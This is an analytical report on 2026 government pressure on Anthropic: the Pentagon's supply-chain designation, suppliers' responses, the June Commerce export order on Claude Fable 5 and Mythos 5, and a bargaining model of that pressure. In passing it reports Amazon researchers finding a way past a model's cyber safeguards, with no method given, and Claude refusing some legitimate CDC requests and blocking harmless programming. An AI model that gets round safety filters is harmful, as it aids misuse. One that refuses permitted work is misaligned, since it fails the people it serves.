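Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and prevent it from working with the Pentagon, anyone affiliated with the Pentagon, or any other agency. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

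Amodei called these threats contradictory, since one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential. They make more sense as bargaining, because each gave Anthropic a reason to sign.

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth posted his own announcement a little over an hour later.

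A source told Axios that Michael was on the phone offering Anthropic a deal at that moment. The deal would have required the company to allow the collection or analysis of data on Americans, including location, browsing and financial records bought from data brokers. If that account is right, the two sides still disagreed over the kind of legal surveillance Amodei had described the day before.

### What the ban would have meant for four suppliers

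Hegseth's ban on "any commercial activity with Anthropic" took effect immediately and made no exception for civilian work. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia all did business with the military, and all four supplied or financed Anthropic.

Obeying the ban would have been hardest for Amazon. It had developed Project Rainier, an $11 billion data-centre campus, specifically for Anthropic, which planned to use about 500,000 of Amazon's Trainium 2 chips there. Amazon also provided cloud and AI services to more than 11,000 US government agencies, according to The Hans India's *Amazon Backs Anthropic AI Despite US Defense Ban*. To keep its military work, Amazon would have had to shut Anthropic out of the campus and stop reselling Claude.

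Google was in much the same position. The two companies then supplied most of Anthropic's compute, so losing both would have stopped most of its training and left it unable to serve most of its users.

Microsoft had become a supplier only three months earlier and offered Claude in its office software and programming tools. It would have had to remove Claude from products used by companies with no connection to the military. Nvidia was an investor, and many of its chips reached Anthropic through cloud companies. On a literal reading, Nvidia could have kept selling chips to Microsoft, but Microsoft could no longer have rented them to Anthropic.

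Hegseth did not define "commercial activity", so it was unclear whether a company could keep the Anthropic shares it already owned. He also expected Anthropic to serve the Pentagon for up to six more months, but the military reached Claude through the platforms of contractors he had just forbidden to deal with Anthropic. Applied literally, the ban would have cut the military off from the only AI model then in its classified systems. Axios reports that the military had used Claude in the operation to capture Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president, and might need it for an operation in Iran.

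The same day, Anthropic replied that Hegseth had no authority to impose such a ban. The law firm Willkie Farr & Gallagher broadly agreed in its advice to contractors, *Anthropic Designated a "Supply Chain Risk"* (2026), but warned that the Pentagon could enforce the ban informally. For instance, a contracting officer might ask bidders whether they had any dealings with Anthropic and favour those that had none.

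### The narrower designation in March

Anthropic received the formal decision on 4 March. Breaking Defense reported that it came as two letters, one under each of the two procurement laws that allow such exclusions. The decision was much milder than the earlier version. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the Pentagon's letter covered Claude only where a customer used it as a direct part of a contract with the department.

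| Company | If it had obeyed the February announcement | Under the March designation |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Stop renting chips and servers to Anthropic; stop reselling Claude | Keep Claude out of its Pentagon work |
| Google | Stop renting chips and servers to Anthropic; stop reselling Claude | Keep Claude out of its Pentagon work |
| Microsoft | Stop selling cloud computing to Anthropic; remove Claude from its products | Keep Claude out of its Pentagon work |
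| Nvidia | Make no direct sales to Anthropic and no new investment | Little change, unless it used Claude in its Pentagon work |

An internal memorandum of 5 March went somewhat further than the letter. The Pentagon's chief information officer told staff to remove Anthropic's products from all the department's systems within 180 days and to write the prohibition into every contract with defence companies. The memorandum still did not require cloud companies to stop renting servers to Anthropic.

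Michael set out the security case in a four-page memorandum. He argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the Pentagon would be running a "black box" from a hostile company. He also wrote that someone in Anthropic's leadership had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. A military has good reason to avoid a supplier that might withdraw during a war. The appeals court accepted much of Michael's argument when it upheld Claude's exclusion in September by two votes to one, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

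The evidence for sabotage was thin, however. The District Court found it undisputed that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once the military had installed it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model of its kind. Amodei had also told the Pentagon that his company had no objection to the operation in question. On the morning of 4 March, two days after writing his memorandum, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here." The email makes it hard to believe that he expected Anthropic to sabotage its software.

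The Pentagon had better grounds for worrying that Claude might refuse a legitimate request. In 2025 the commercial version refused some prompts from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic helped fix the problem. A similar refusal could be dangerous in combat. That risk would justify more testing or a different supplier, but it is irrelevant to whether Amazon should rent servers to Anthropic for civilian use.

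Some Pentagon officials told Defense One (2026) that the move was legally "dubious", and one who managed information security called it "ideological".

### How suppliers and investors responded

At first the large suppliers protested as a group. On 4 March the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, published a letter expressing concern about the use of a supply-chain risk designation to settle a procurement dispute. Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (2026) lists Amazon, Nvidia, Apple and Anthropic's competitor OpenAI among the association's members. The letter did not name Anthropic, and because it came from the association, the companies could object without any of them having to confront Hegseth individually.

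After the formal letters arrived, Microsoft told CNN that its lawyers had studied the designation and concluded that it could keep offering Claude to everyone except the Pentagon, according to a report carried by KQ2, a local television station. On 6 March Google said it understood that the decision "does not preclude us from working with Anthropic on non-defense related projects", as quoted in *Tech giants say Anthropic tools will remain available for nondefense work* (2026). Amazon took the same position. All three companies answered reporters through spokespeople and issued no public statements of their own, according to The Decoder's *Despite Pentagon ban, Google, AWS, and Microsoft stick with Anthropic's AI models*.

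The suppliers did carry out the narrower order. By 10 March Amazon was helping customers move their Pentagon work from Claude to other models on its cloud, Lamba (2026) reported in *Amazon transitions defense workloads, keeps Claude for others*. This cost Amazon little, since those customers would still be paying it.

The companies' statements were mostly about selling Claude, but their later conduct shows they also kept supplying compute. Amazon and Google promised Anthropic their new investments in April, and SpaceX, another military contractor, signed its lease in May. A judge had already suspended the ban on commercial activity, so these deals were less risky than they would have been in the first week of March.

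Investors were more nervous. Reuters reported on 5 March that some were racing to contain the fallout, and 1789 Capital, a venture firm associated with Donald Trump Jr., abandoned an investment worth hundreds of millions of dollars. A settlement would have been the quickest way to contain the fallout, and an investor who wants one can tell the chief executive privately. Such pressure leaves little public evidence, but there is no sign that it changed Anthropic's position.

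Several trade associations for government contractors filed a brief in Anthropic's lawsuit, describing "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen" and members who had to rebuild products that contained Claude. The associations feared that the government could punish their members the same way, without any findings or process. In a separate brief, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that punishing Anthropic would discourage experts from speaking openly about how people might misuse AI.

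### The contractors that dropped Claude

Many companies that depended on defence contracts gave up Claude voluntarily. Harstrick, an investor, said most of his companies had large defence contracts and were therefore "very strict in their interpretation of the requirements". These companies were already replacing Claude, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*, which also cites a report that Lockheed Martin was expected to remove it.

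The fear spread beyond defence. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. More than a hundred business customers asked Anthropic what might happen to them if they stayed.

These companies were Anthropic's customers, so Anthropic lost sales when they left but kept its compute. The threat worked well on them because they could replace Claude in weeks or months, while losing the Pentagon's business might have ruined them.

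### OpenAI's deal and the search for replacements

OpenAI announced its agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's post. Axios reported that OpenAI had red lines similar to Anthropic's and robust technical safeguards to enforce them. In an internal memo that soon leaked, Amodei dismissed the safeguards as "safety theater". On 5 March he apologised for the memo's tone and added that even OpenAI had later described its deal as confusing.

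If OpenAI's limits were as strict as Anthropic's, the Pentagon must have objected mainly to Anthropic itself. If they were looser, the Pentagon got roughly what it had asked for. These explanations may both be partly true. The first fits the government's later argument in court that it could not trust Anthropic. The second gains some support from the concern that OpenAI's limits rest on existing law, which Amodei thought left a gap.

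Elon Musk's xAI had already agreed to let the military use its Grok model in classified systems. Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees petitioned their companies to adopt Anthropic's position, with little visible effect on the Pentagon's choice of suppliers. By June, the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements for Claude across its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

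Replacing Anthropic's products took a long time. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reported that in mid-March the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, expected to need more than a month just to start moving away from the Anthropic products the military was using in Iran. He was pursuing several language models at once, which would leave the Pentagon less exposed the next time a supplier refused one of its terms.

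The Pentagon missed its target of removing Claude by the end of August. In early October, the BBC reported that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products. The removal took longer than planned because so many systems relied on Claude, according to 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*. One was Maven, a platform run by the software company Palantir that sorts and analyses intelligence. Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), a Spanish version of the BBC's story, adds that the department had to move this work to other models.

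Other parts of the government were less hostile. In April, news outlets reported that NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, were deploying Anthropic's new Mythos model. In September, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick declared, "We trust Anthropic." The next day, Michael posted that the company was still a supply-chain risk for the Pentagon and the defence industry, as Curi (2026) reported in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*.

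Anthropic kept both restrictions throughout. The Pentagon never got Claude on its own terms, but it found other labs willing to supply the military.

### Why the suppliers never cut Anthropic off

The wider ban in Hegseth's post disappeared partly because of the law. When the Pentagon's staff turned the post into a formal decision on 4 March, they had to fit it to statutes that cover only government purchasing. No court forced the change, since Anthropic did not sue until five days later and a judge did not rule for three weeks. The prospect of a lawsuit may have contributed, because Anthropic had promised one on the first evening. The judge later found that Hegseth's directive had "no legal effect", according to Law & Crime's *Pete Hegseth ran right into 'classic' violation of Constitution with 'Orwellian' directive*. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Preliminary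 Injunction Order* (2026) then blocked the ban but left the Pentagon free to choose other AI providers.

But the same law applied to every contractor, and many smaller ones still dropped Claude. Amazon and Google had more reason to keep it, because they had huge investments in Anthropic and many customers who wanted Claude. They could also risk annoying an official while their lawyers studied the law, which a defence start-up with one large customer could not do.

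Enforcing the ban would also have hurt the Pentagon. It was using Claude in a war, and it relied on some of the same cloud companies that served Anthropic. If Amazon had kept Anthropic as a customer, the military would have had to replace a cloud provider during the fighting. Replacing a single AI model took it about seven months. These risks explain the Pentagon's restraint in spring better than in autumn, when it no longer needed Claude, but by then the District Court had struck down the ban.

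Hegseth may never have intended to enforce the ban in full. Michael kept negotiating for days after the announcement, which suggests that the threat was partly a bargaining tool. The District Court concluded that officials wanted to make a public example of Anthropic. They could do that without full enforcement, by frightening the company's customers and showing other labs what might happen if they refused.

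The Pentagon's own needs and the narrow statutes probably mattered most in the first week, because they explain why the letters were milder. The suppliers' interests explain why they used all the freedom those letters left them. How they would have responded to a lawful order to stop renting servers to Anthropic is much less certain, since none of them received one. Amazon was moving Pentagon work off Claude within six days of the actual order.

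## Worked case: the June 2026 export order against two Anthropic models

Amazon kept Anthropic as a customer despite the Pentagon's threats. Three months later, it gave the government a report about a weakness in the lab's newest model. The Commerce Department responded with an order that took two models offline worldwide. This time, officials wanted Anthropic to be more cautious than the company thought necessary.

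### Three days on the market

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for general use. Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defending important software. In the month before the launch, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on cybersecurity safeguards. It also set Fable 5's filters to let fewer dangerous requests through, even though this meant blocking many harmless ones.

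Anthropic had told officials about the launch several times and they had not objected, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. Another person close to Anthropic told Reuters reporter Freifeld that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release.

Researchers at Amazon then found a way past some of the safeguards. Amazon called administration officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June to share the researchers' report. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with senior officials himself, according to press accounts collected in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's model* (Nolan, 2026). Axios reports that at least five other companies, which it does not name, also called officials that evening or the next morning.

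Accounts of Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early in the day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", but would not explain the threat. Amodei argued his case in a series of tense calls. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* lists the commerce secretary, the treasury secretary and the national cyber director among the officials who took part. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly told Amodei he was making a bad decision.

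Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. By about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5.

### What the letter required

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an is-informed letter, which took effect at once. Anthropic had to apply for a licence before it exported or transferred either model "to any destination worldwide" or to any "foreign person", according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and set no end date.

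An individual is a "foreign person" if they are neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. Sharing controlled technology with a foreign person inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. If a Canadian engineer on a work visa opened Fable 5 at Anthropic's office in San Francisco, the government could treat that as an export to Canada.

Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, although the order did not bar Americans from using them. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, and the order applied immediately, so any foreign user who stayed connected could have put it in breach.

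The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. Rozenshtein (2026) warned in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that controls on foreign employees might shut out some of the researchers the company needed to fix the problem. Anthropic's other models stayed online.

### Does using a model count as exporting it?

Lutnick gave two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation that lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military-intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

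Mayer Brown calls two steps in the government's reasoning new. Commerce had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, as opposed to its source code or its weights (the numbers a model learns in training), and it had never treated letting someone use a model over the internet as an export. In official opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. Companies had relied on those opinions for years, and the department still had them on its website when Lutnick sent his letter. In January, the House had passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought the existing law did not cover it.

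The government could have aimed the order at three different things, which Rozenshtein separates:

| What the government controls | Whom it affects | Main legal difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Foreign staff who work with them | Few, but ordinary users never receive the weights |
| Dangerous answers from the model | Foreign users who receive them | Commerce would have to show which answers help people build or use controlled items |
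| Any use of the model | Every foreign user | Commerce's own opinions on remote access |

Lutnick chose the broadest option, which had the weakest legal basis. Rozenshtein still thought the order had a plausible legal framework, unlike the Pentagon's attempt to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He thought a ban on all foreign use would depend on showing that Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate, which the two sides disputed.

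Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that a deemed export requires the "release" of technology, and that Commerce said in a 2016 rule that merely potential access is not a release. A Fable 5 user sends a question and gets an answer without seeing the weights, the design or the code.

Commerce's best reply may be to point to distillation, in which a rival lab asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself complained that Chinese labs do this. If enough answers can reproduce much of a model's ability, then access starts to look like a transfer of technology. The essay responds that the deemed-export rule expressly excludes finished programs, even though an engineer can sometimes work backwards from one to its source code, slowly and imperfectly. It would be odd to treat the possibility of distillation more strictly.

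Another problem was that Lutnick applied the military-intelligence rule, which concerns particular countries, to all foreigners, including citizens of close allies. Mayer Brown found no precedent for this, though it accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave some factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services.

On 18 June four House members from both parties asked Lutnick whether he had followed the interagency and public notice process that the Act requires before the government identifies an emerging technology. Their letter also asked what evidence he had and what Anthropic would have to do to get the models back (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that is-informed letters did not need one (S&P Global, 2026).

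Anthropic complied with the order and negotiated. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Commerce lifted the controls a week later.

### How dangerous was the weakness?

David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, gave the administration's side that weekend. He said that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had found the weakness, that officials had asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Sacks claimed that the weakness could make a cyber weapon operable. A senior White House official told Politico that the order was "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". Another source, who knew the government's thinking, told Axios that officials would never have acted if Anthropic had moved to fix the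 problem or pause access.

Anthropic agreed that the weakness existed but thought it minor. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on the evening of the order, the company wrote that the technique had turned up a small number of simple, known flaws. It added that if recalling a model over such a finding became the general rule, nearly all new releases by every frontier lab would stop. Anthropic later tested eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and two from OpenAI. All eight could reproduce the most serious item in Amazon's report, a demonstration of how to exploit one flaw.

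Before the order, Anthropic asked Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, to review Amazon's report. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she concluded that the model had done ordinary defensive work and that the order was "heavy-handed and hasty". Moussouris helped write the international standards for disclosing software flaws and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee.

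But Anthropic chose Moussouris, and she believed she was the only outside expert who had read the report. More than 80 security executives and experts, including Moussouris, signed an open letter against the controls, but she acknowledged that the others had not seen the report. The letter is good evidence that defenders valued the model, but much weaker evidence about what Amazon found.

Some officials objected to Moussouris's politics. Kahn (2026) relays Axios's reporting that the administration saw her as a "radical Democrat" and that Anthropic's decision to consult her may have made the situation worse. Her politics have no bearing on whether she read the report correctly.

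Semafor reported a more serious possibility, that the government suspected a group linked to China had already used the technique. Semafor could not establish the basis for the suspicion, and Anthropic said the White House had never mentioned it.

The public evidence on the finding favours Anthropic. The company named the models that could do the same thing, so others can check, whereas the government has published no test results. Kessler said the government makes its own assessments and pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested Fable 5's original and improved safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

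The officials had a better argument about the capabilities of the underlying model. One told Axios that the administration did not consider other models a national security threat because they were less capable than Mythos. A small gap in the safeguards of a very capable hacking model is more worrying than the same gap in a weaker one, because somebody may find a way to widen it. Nobody in the government could have known on Thursday night whether that would happen. It was reasonable to ask Anthropic to pause Fable 5 for a few days of testing because of this risk, and Anthropic might have been wise to agree. But the risk hardly justified barring the company's own foreign engineers from the model.

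Anthropic also did not dispute that the government should be able to stop a dangerous release. Days before the order, Amodei had argued in an essay that the government should have the power to block models that outside assessors found unacceptably risky, with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Anthropic objected that Lutnick had acted without a transparent process or agreed technical facts.

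Anthropic's earlier quarrel with the Pentagon made the motive for the order harder to determine. Sacks denied any connection between the two, but Hegseth celebrated the order and said it proved he had been right to expel Anthropic from the Pentagon. Just Security saw no clear reason why Commerce had singled out Anthropic. The Mythos threshold is one possible reason, though the government did not publish it as a rule.

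### What Anthropic agreed to

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington, where they met Commerce officials on 15 June. A second letter from Lutnick, dated 26 June, allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 again to its own foreign staff and to a list of approved American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, including their foreign employees. Fable 5 remained unavailable. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

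Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, lists three commitments in his final letter. Anthropic would find and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Lutnick addressed the letter to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, and the firm reads this as a sign that the two sides had bypassed Amodei in their negotiations.

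The exact terms are not public, but Anthropic described what it planned to do:

- Give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help them.
- Tell officials quickly about serious ways around the safeguards, and let them test the fixes.
- Set aside a significant amount of compute for government testing and research.
- Work with the government and other labs on a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

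Anthropic had already been working with government testers for nearly two years, so some of this might have happened without the order. The company did not say which commitments were new.

It also trained a new filter, which by its own measurement blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during routine programming. Moussouris had predicted that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. Judging by the 99% figure, she seems to have been too pessimistic about the fix, but she was right that it would have a drawback.

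Anthropic therefore changed its safety policy under pressure in June, after refusing to do so in February. The June change was easier to accept because it made the company's rules stricter in a direction it already favoured, with some inconvenience to users, whereas the Pentagon had asked it to abandon two principles.

Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, as Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters. Spencer Fane points out that Lutnick set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. An official who disliked a later Anthropic decision could threaten to reimpose the requirement, even if the decision was unrelated to cybersecurity. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that similar actions could happen again, according to Business Standard.

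Lutnick described the outcome differently, writing on X that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests, Fortune (2026) reported. That aim is much wider than closing one gap in a model's safeguards.

### OpenAI's limited release

OpenAI was about to launch GPT-5.6 while the two Anthropic models were offline. Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked OpenAI to release the model first to a small group of government-approved partners. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

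OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, it announced a limited preview. WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* reports that OpenAI executives said they sent the government a list of customers and got feedback on it, but could not share details of how the White House made its choices. The company called the preview a "short-term step" in a statement (The National, 2026) and added that such a process should not become "the long-term default" (WCCB Charlotte, *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*).

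The delay was short. The White House cleared the model after technical tests and talks with OpenAI's executives, and OpenAI scheduled the general release for 9 July, according to *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026).

A limited release can be an ordinary safety measure. The Information noted that Anthropic had released an earlier version of Mythos to selected partners in April. But when the government helps choose the partners, officials gain influence over which companies get the best tools first.

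Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI described its arrangement as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's order. No legal order required it, but OpenAI had just seen Commerce take a competitor's two best models off the market, and refusing the same government two weeks later would have been risky. One person told Axios that the Anthropic order had created "a de-facto licensing regime". Kessler came close to agreeing in July. Asked how the government could get the next lab to come forward, he said companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process the president had set up in June.

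### Amazon's part

Amazon was Anthropic's cloud supplier, investor and reseller when it called the White House. The call is an example of the panopticon effect, since the government learned about a lab from a company the lab depended on.

The case fits Farrell and Newman's theory only loosely. SWIFT held records that nobody else had, whereas Amazon's researchers found the weakness by testing a model, and any paying customer could have tried the same thing on Fable 5. But according to Moussouris, the researchers also tested Mythos, which only chosen partners could use.

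Amazon's position probably mattered more to how officials received the report. Sacks emphasised that the report came from a partner both sides trusted. An independent researcher with the same findings would have struggled to reach senior officials by phone that night, and might have gone to Anthropic first.

Amazon's reason for testing the safeguards is unclear. Politico quoted a source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, but Nolan could not establish whether the tests were Amazon's own idea. Kahn adds that nobody has explained when Amazon first contacted Anthropic about the problem. Amazon said only that "it's not uncommon for governments to seek our counsel on potential security risks", and that it does not share the details.

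Amazon may have had several motives. It could have faced blame if someone had used Fable 5 through its cloud to attack a company. It might also have wanted to please the government after the dispute in March, or to hold back a competitor. But Amazon had billions of dollars invested in the lab and lost a new product when the model went offline, which counts against that last motive. No public evidence settles the matter, and Jassy may simply have been worried by what his researchers showed him.

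The government has not confirmed that Amazon's warning led to the order. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had called. He told the committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. If so, the evaluation was quick, since Lutnick's letter arrived less than a day after Amazon called on Thursday night.

Whatever the motive, a lab's supplier took a safety concern to the state, and the state acted on it before the lab had persuaded anyone that it was minor. That could be valuable if a lab were hiding a serious danger. It also gives suppliers a reason to test their customers' models, and labs a reason to share less with their suppliers. Anthropic instead began working with Amazon, Google and Microsoft on a common scale for rating how serious such weaknesses are. If they agree on one, officials will be able to check the next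 warning against it.

Commerce used information from a supplier but did not pressure Anthropic through one. Lutnick sent the order to Anthropic, and none of its cloud providers had to stop renting it computers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft stopped offering Fable 5 on their cloud services because Anthropic withdrew it. Officials did not need to involve them because Anthropic obeyed within about five hours. If it had refused, Commerce could have tried sending similar letters to the cloud companies that offered the model.

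The concentration index does not measure this kind of risk. Anthropic lost its two best models for more than two weeks without losing any compute, and a lab that owned all its data centres would have received the same letter.

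## Estimate how much pressure reaches a lab's safety policies

Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand in February 2026 and largely went along with the Commerce Department's in June. A simple bargaining model helps explain the difference and gives a rough estimate of how much pressure a threat to a lab's suppliers adds to the threat of losing a contract.

### The model

A lab gives way if

C < p × L

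where C is what changing the policy would cost the lab, p is the chance that the government carries out its threat, and L is what the lab would lose if it did. This is Clayton and colleagues' participation constraint with some doubt added about the threat. C covers more than money. Staff may resign over the change, customers may trust the lab less, and its leaders may simply think the new policy is wrong.

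A supplier drops the lab if

G > B + S

where G is the government business the supplier would lose by refusing, B is what the lab's business is worth to it, and S is how much its own stake in the lab would fall in value.

A threat to cut off a lab's compute works only if the supplier obeys, so the lab's decision depends on the supplier's. Suppose there is a 20% chance that officials keep up the demand despite lawsuits, and a 25% chance that the supplier gives in if they do. The lab should then put p, the chance that the supplier cuts it off, at 5%.

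### Anthropic's choice

Anthropic's two-year agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million. In February 2026 the company announced that its revenue was running at $14 billion a year, so the agreement was worth at most about 0.7% of its revenue each year. Anthropic could afford to lose the agreement, and it offered to help the military move to another provider in a letter that Breaking Defense quoted.

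Losing Amazon and Google would have been far worse for Anthropic than losing the $200 million contract, because they provided most of its compute. If their departure had stopped three-quarters of the business, Anthropic would have lost $10.5 billion a year in revenue. A 2% chance of that loss is about as bad as losing the contract for certain. At the 5% chance used in the example, the expected loss is $525 million, more than two and a half times the value of the contract.

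The gap is even wider if Anthropic considered its market value, which investors had just put at $380 billion. If a cut-off would halve that value, even a one-in-a-thousand chance of it would matter about as much as the contract.

Most of the leverage therefore lay in the threat to suppliers, provided Anthropic believed it, and Anthropic had reason to doubt it. *A Guide to the Pentagon's Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that legal scholars said the Pentagon could not stop its contractors from investing in Anthropic, and quotes Rozenshtein calling the ban on commercial activity "flatly illegal".

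An outsider cannot tell from Anthropic's refusal how much it valued its two restrictions. If it put the chance of a cut-off at 5%, it must have valued them at more than $725 million, counting the lost contract. If it expected the ban to fail in court, it could have valued them at much less and still refused.

Refusing also brought Anthropic some business, which the model leaves out. Axios' *Tech companies aren't slowing relationships with Anthropic* reports that Claude became the most downloaded app in the United States after the designation. According to data from Ramp, which handles business spending, the share of firms choosing Anthropic over OpenAI for their first AI contract surged. Some of these customers may have come for the product rather than because of the dispute.

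In June, by contrast, all the terms favored accepting the stricter safeguards that officials wanted. The Commerce order was already in force, so p was 1, and Anthropic's two best models were offline. The safeguards were a small burden compared with that loss.

### Amazon's choice

Nolan reports that Amazon's stake in Anthropic was worth about $74 billion on paper in an April 2026 filing, with $42.2 billion in convertible notes (loans that can turn into shares) and the rest in preferred stock. Anthropic also promised in April to spend more than $100 billion with Amazon over ten years. That promise came after Hegseth's threat, so Amazon had less than these amounts to lose in the week he made it.

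Amazon's federal revenue is harder to find. Washington Technology's *2026 Top 100* (2026), a ranking of government contractors, gives $333 million for Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), including $277 million from defence. That is about 0.2% of AWS's revenue, which Amazon (2026) put at an annual rate of $184 billion by the third quarter.

The true federal figure must be higher, because agencies also buy Amazon's services through partners and resellers, as described in Carahsoft's *Amazon Web Services Government Solution Offer to US Federal Government Purchase Guide*, and public contract data leave out classified work. Two Pentagon contracts alone could bring in nearly $480 million a year. One, for a data platform called Advana, is worth up to $846 million over three years, according to HigherGov (2025). The other is a $581 million Air Force contract that runs to December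 2028, according to CRN's *AWS Wins $581M Cloud Deal From U.S. Air Force’s Cloud One Program*.

Contract ceilings can make the business look larger than it is. The Pentagon's main cloud contract has a ceiling of $9 billion, according to AFCEA's *Amazon Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability Contract*. But by early 2025 the Pentagon had placed only about $2 billion of orders, split among four companies, according to the *U.S. Federal Cloud Ecosystem Report* (2025) from the market-research firm TBR. TBR expected the whole federal cloud market to reach $20 billion to $21 billion in fiscal 2025, with Microsoft and Oracle winning most of the direct awards. A third of that market, about $7 billion a year, is therefore a generous guess for Amazon's share.

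Comparing $7 billion a year directly with $74 billion and $100 billion would be misleading, because a stake is an asset and revenue is not profit. The table assumes that Amazon looks ten years ahead and keeps a third of its cloud revenue as profit. The last column shows how much federal revenue would have to be at risk before Amazon gained financially by dropping Anthropic.

| What Amazon loses by dropping Anthropic | Loss over ten years | Break-even federal revenue |
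|---|---|---|
| Half the value of its stake, and all the profit on Anthropic's $100 billion | $70 billion | $21 billion a year |
| Half the value of its stake, but it rents the machines to others | $37 billion | $11 billion a year |
| A quarter of the value of its stake, and it rents the machines to others | $19 billion | $6 billion a year |

The second row is probably the most realistic. Amazon's chief executive told investors in October that customers took new capacity almost as soon as the company installed it, according to the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. In that row, Amazon should drop Anthropic only if Amazon's federal revenue is as high as $7 billion and Anthropic would lose little value without Amazon, perhaps because Google could take over most of the work.

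Officials can threaten more than existing cloud contracts. Amazon said in late 2025 that it would spend up to $50 billion on data centres for government agencies (Bloomberg Government, *Amazon to Spend $50 Billion to Expand AI Services to US Agencies*, 2025). It is unlikely to spend that much on customers worth $333 million a year, so it must expect federal sales to grow a great deal. It also needs building permits and has to deal with competition authorities. The expected sales, the permits and the dealings with competition authorities all raise G, but nobody outside the company can estimate well by how much.

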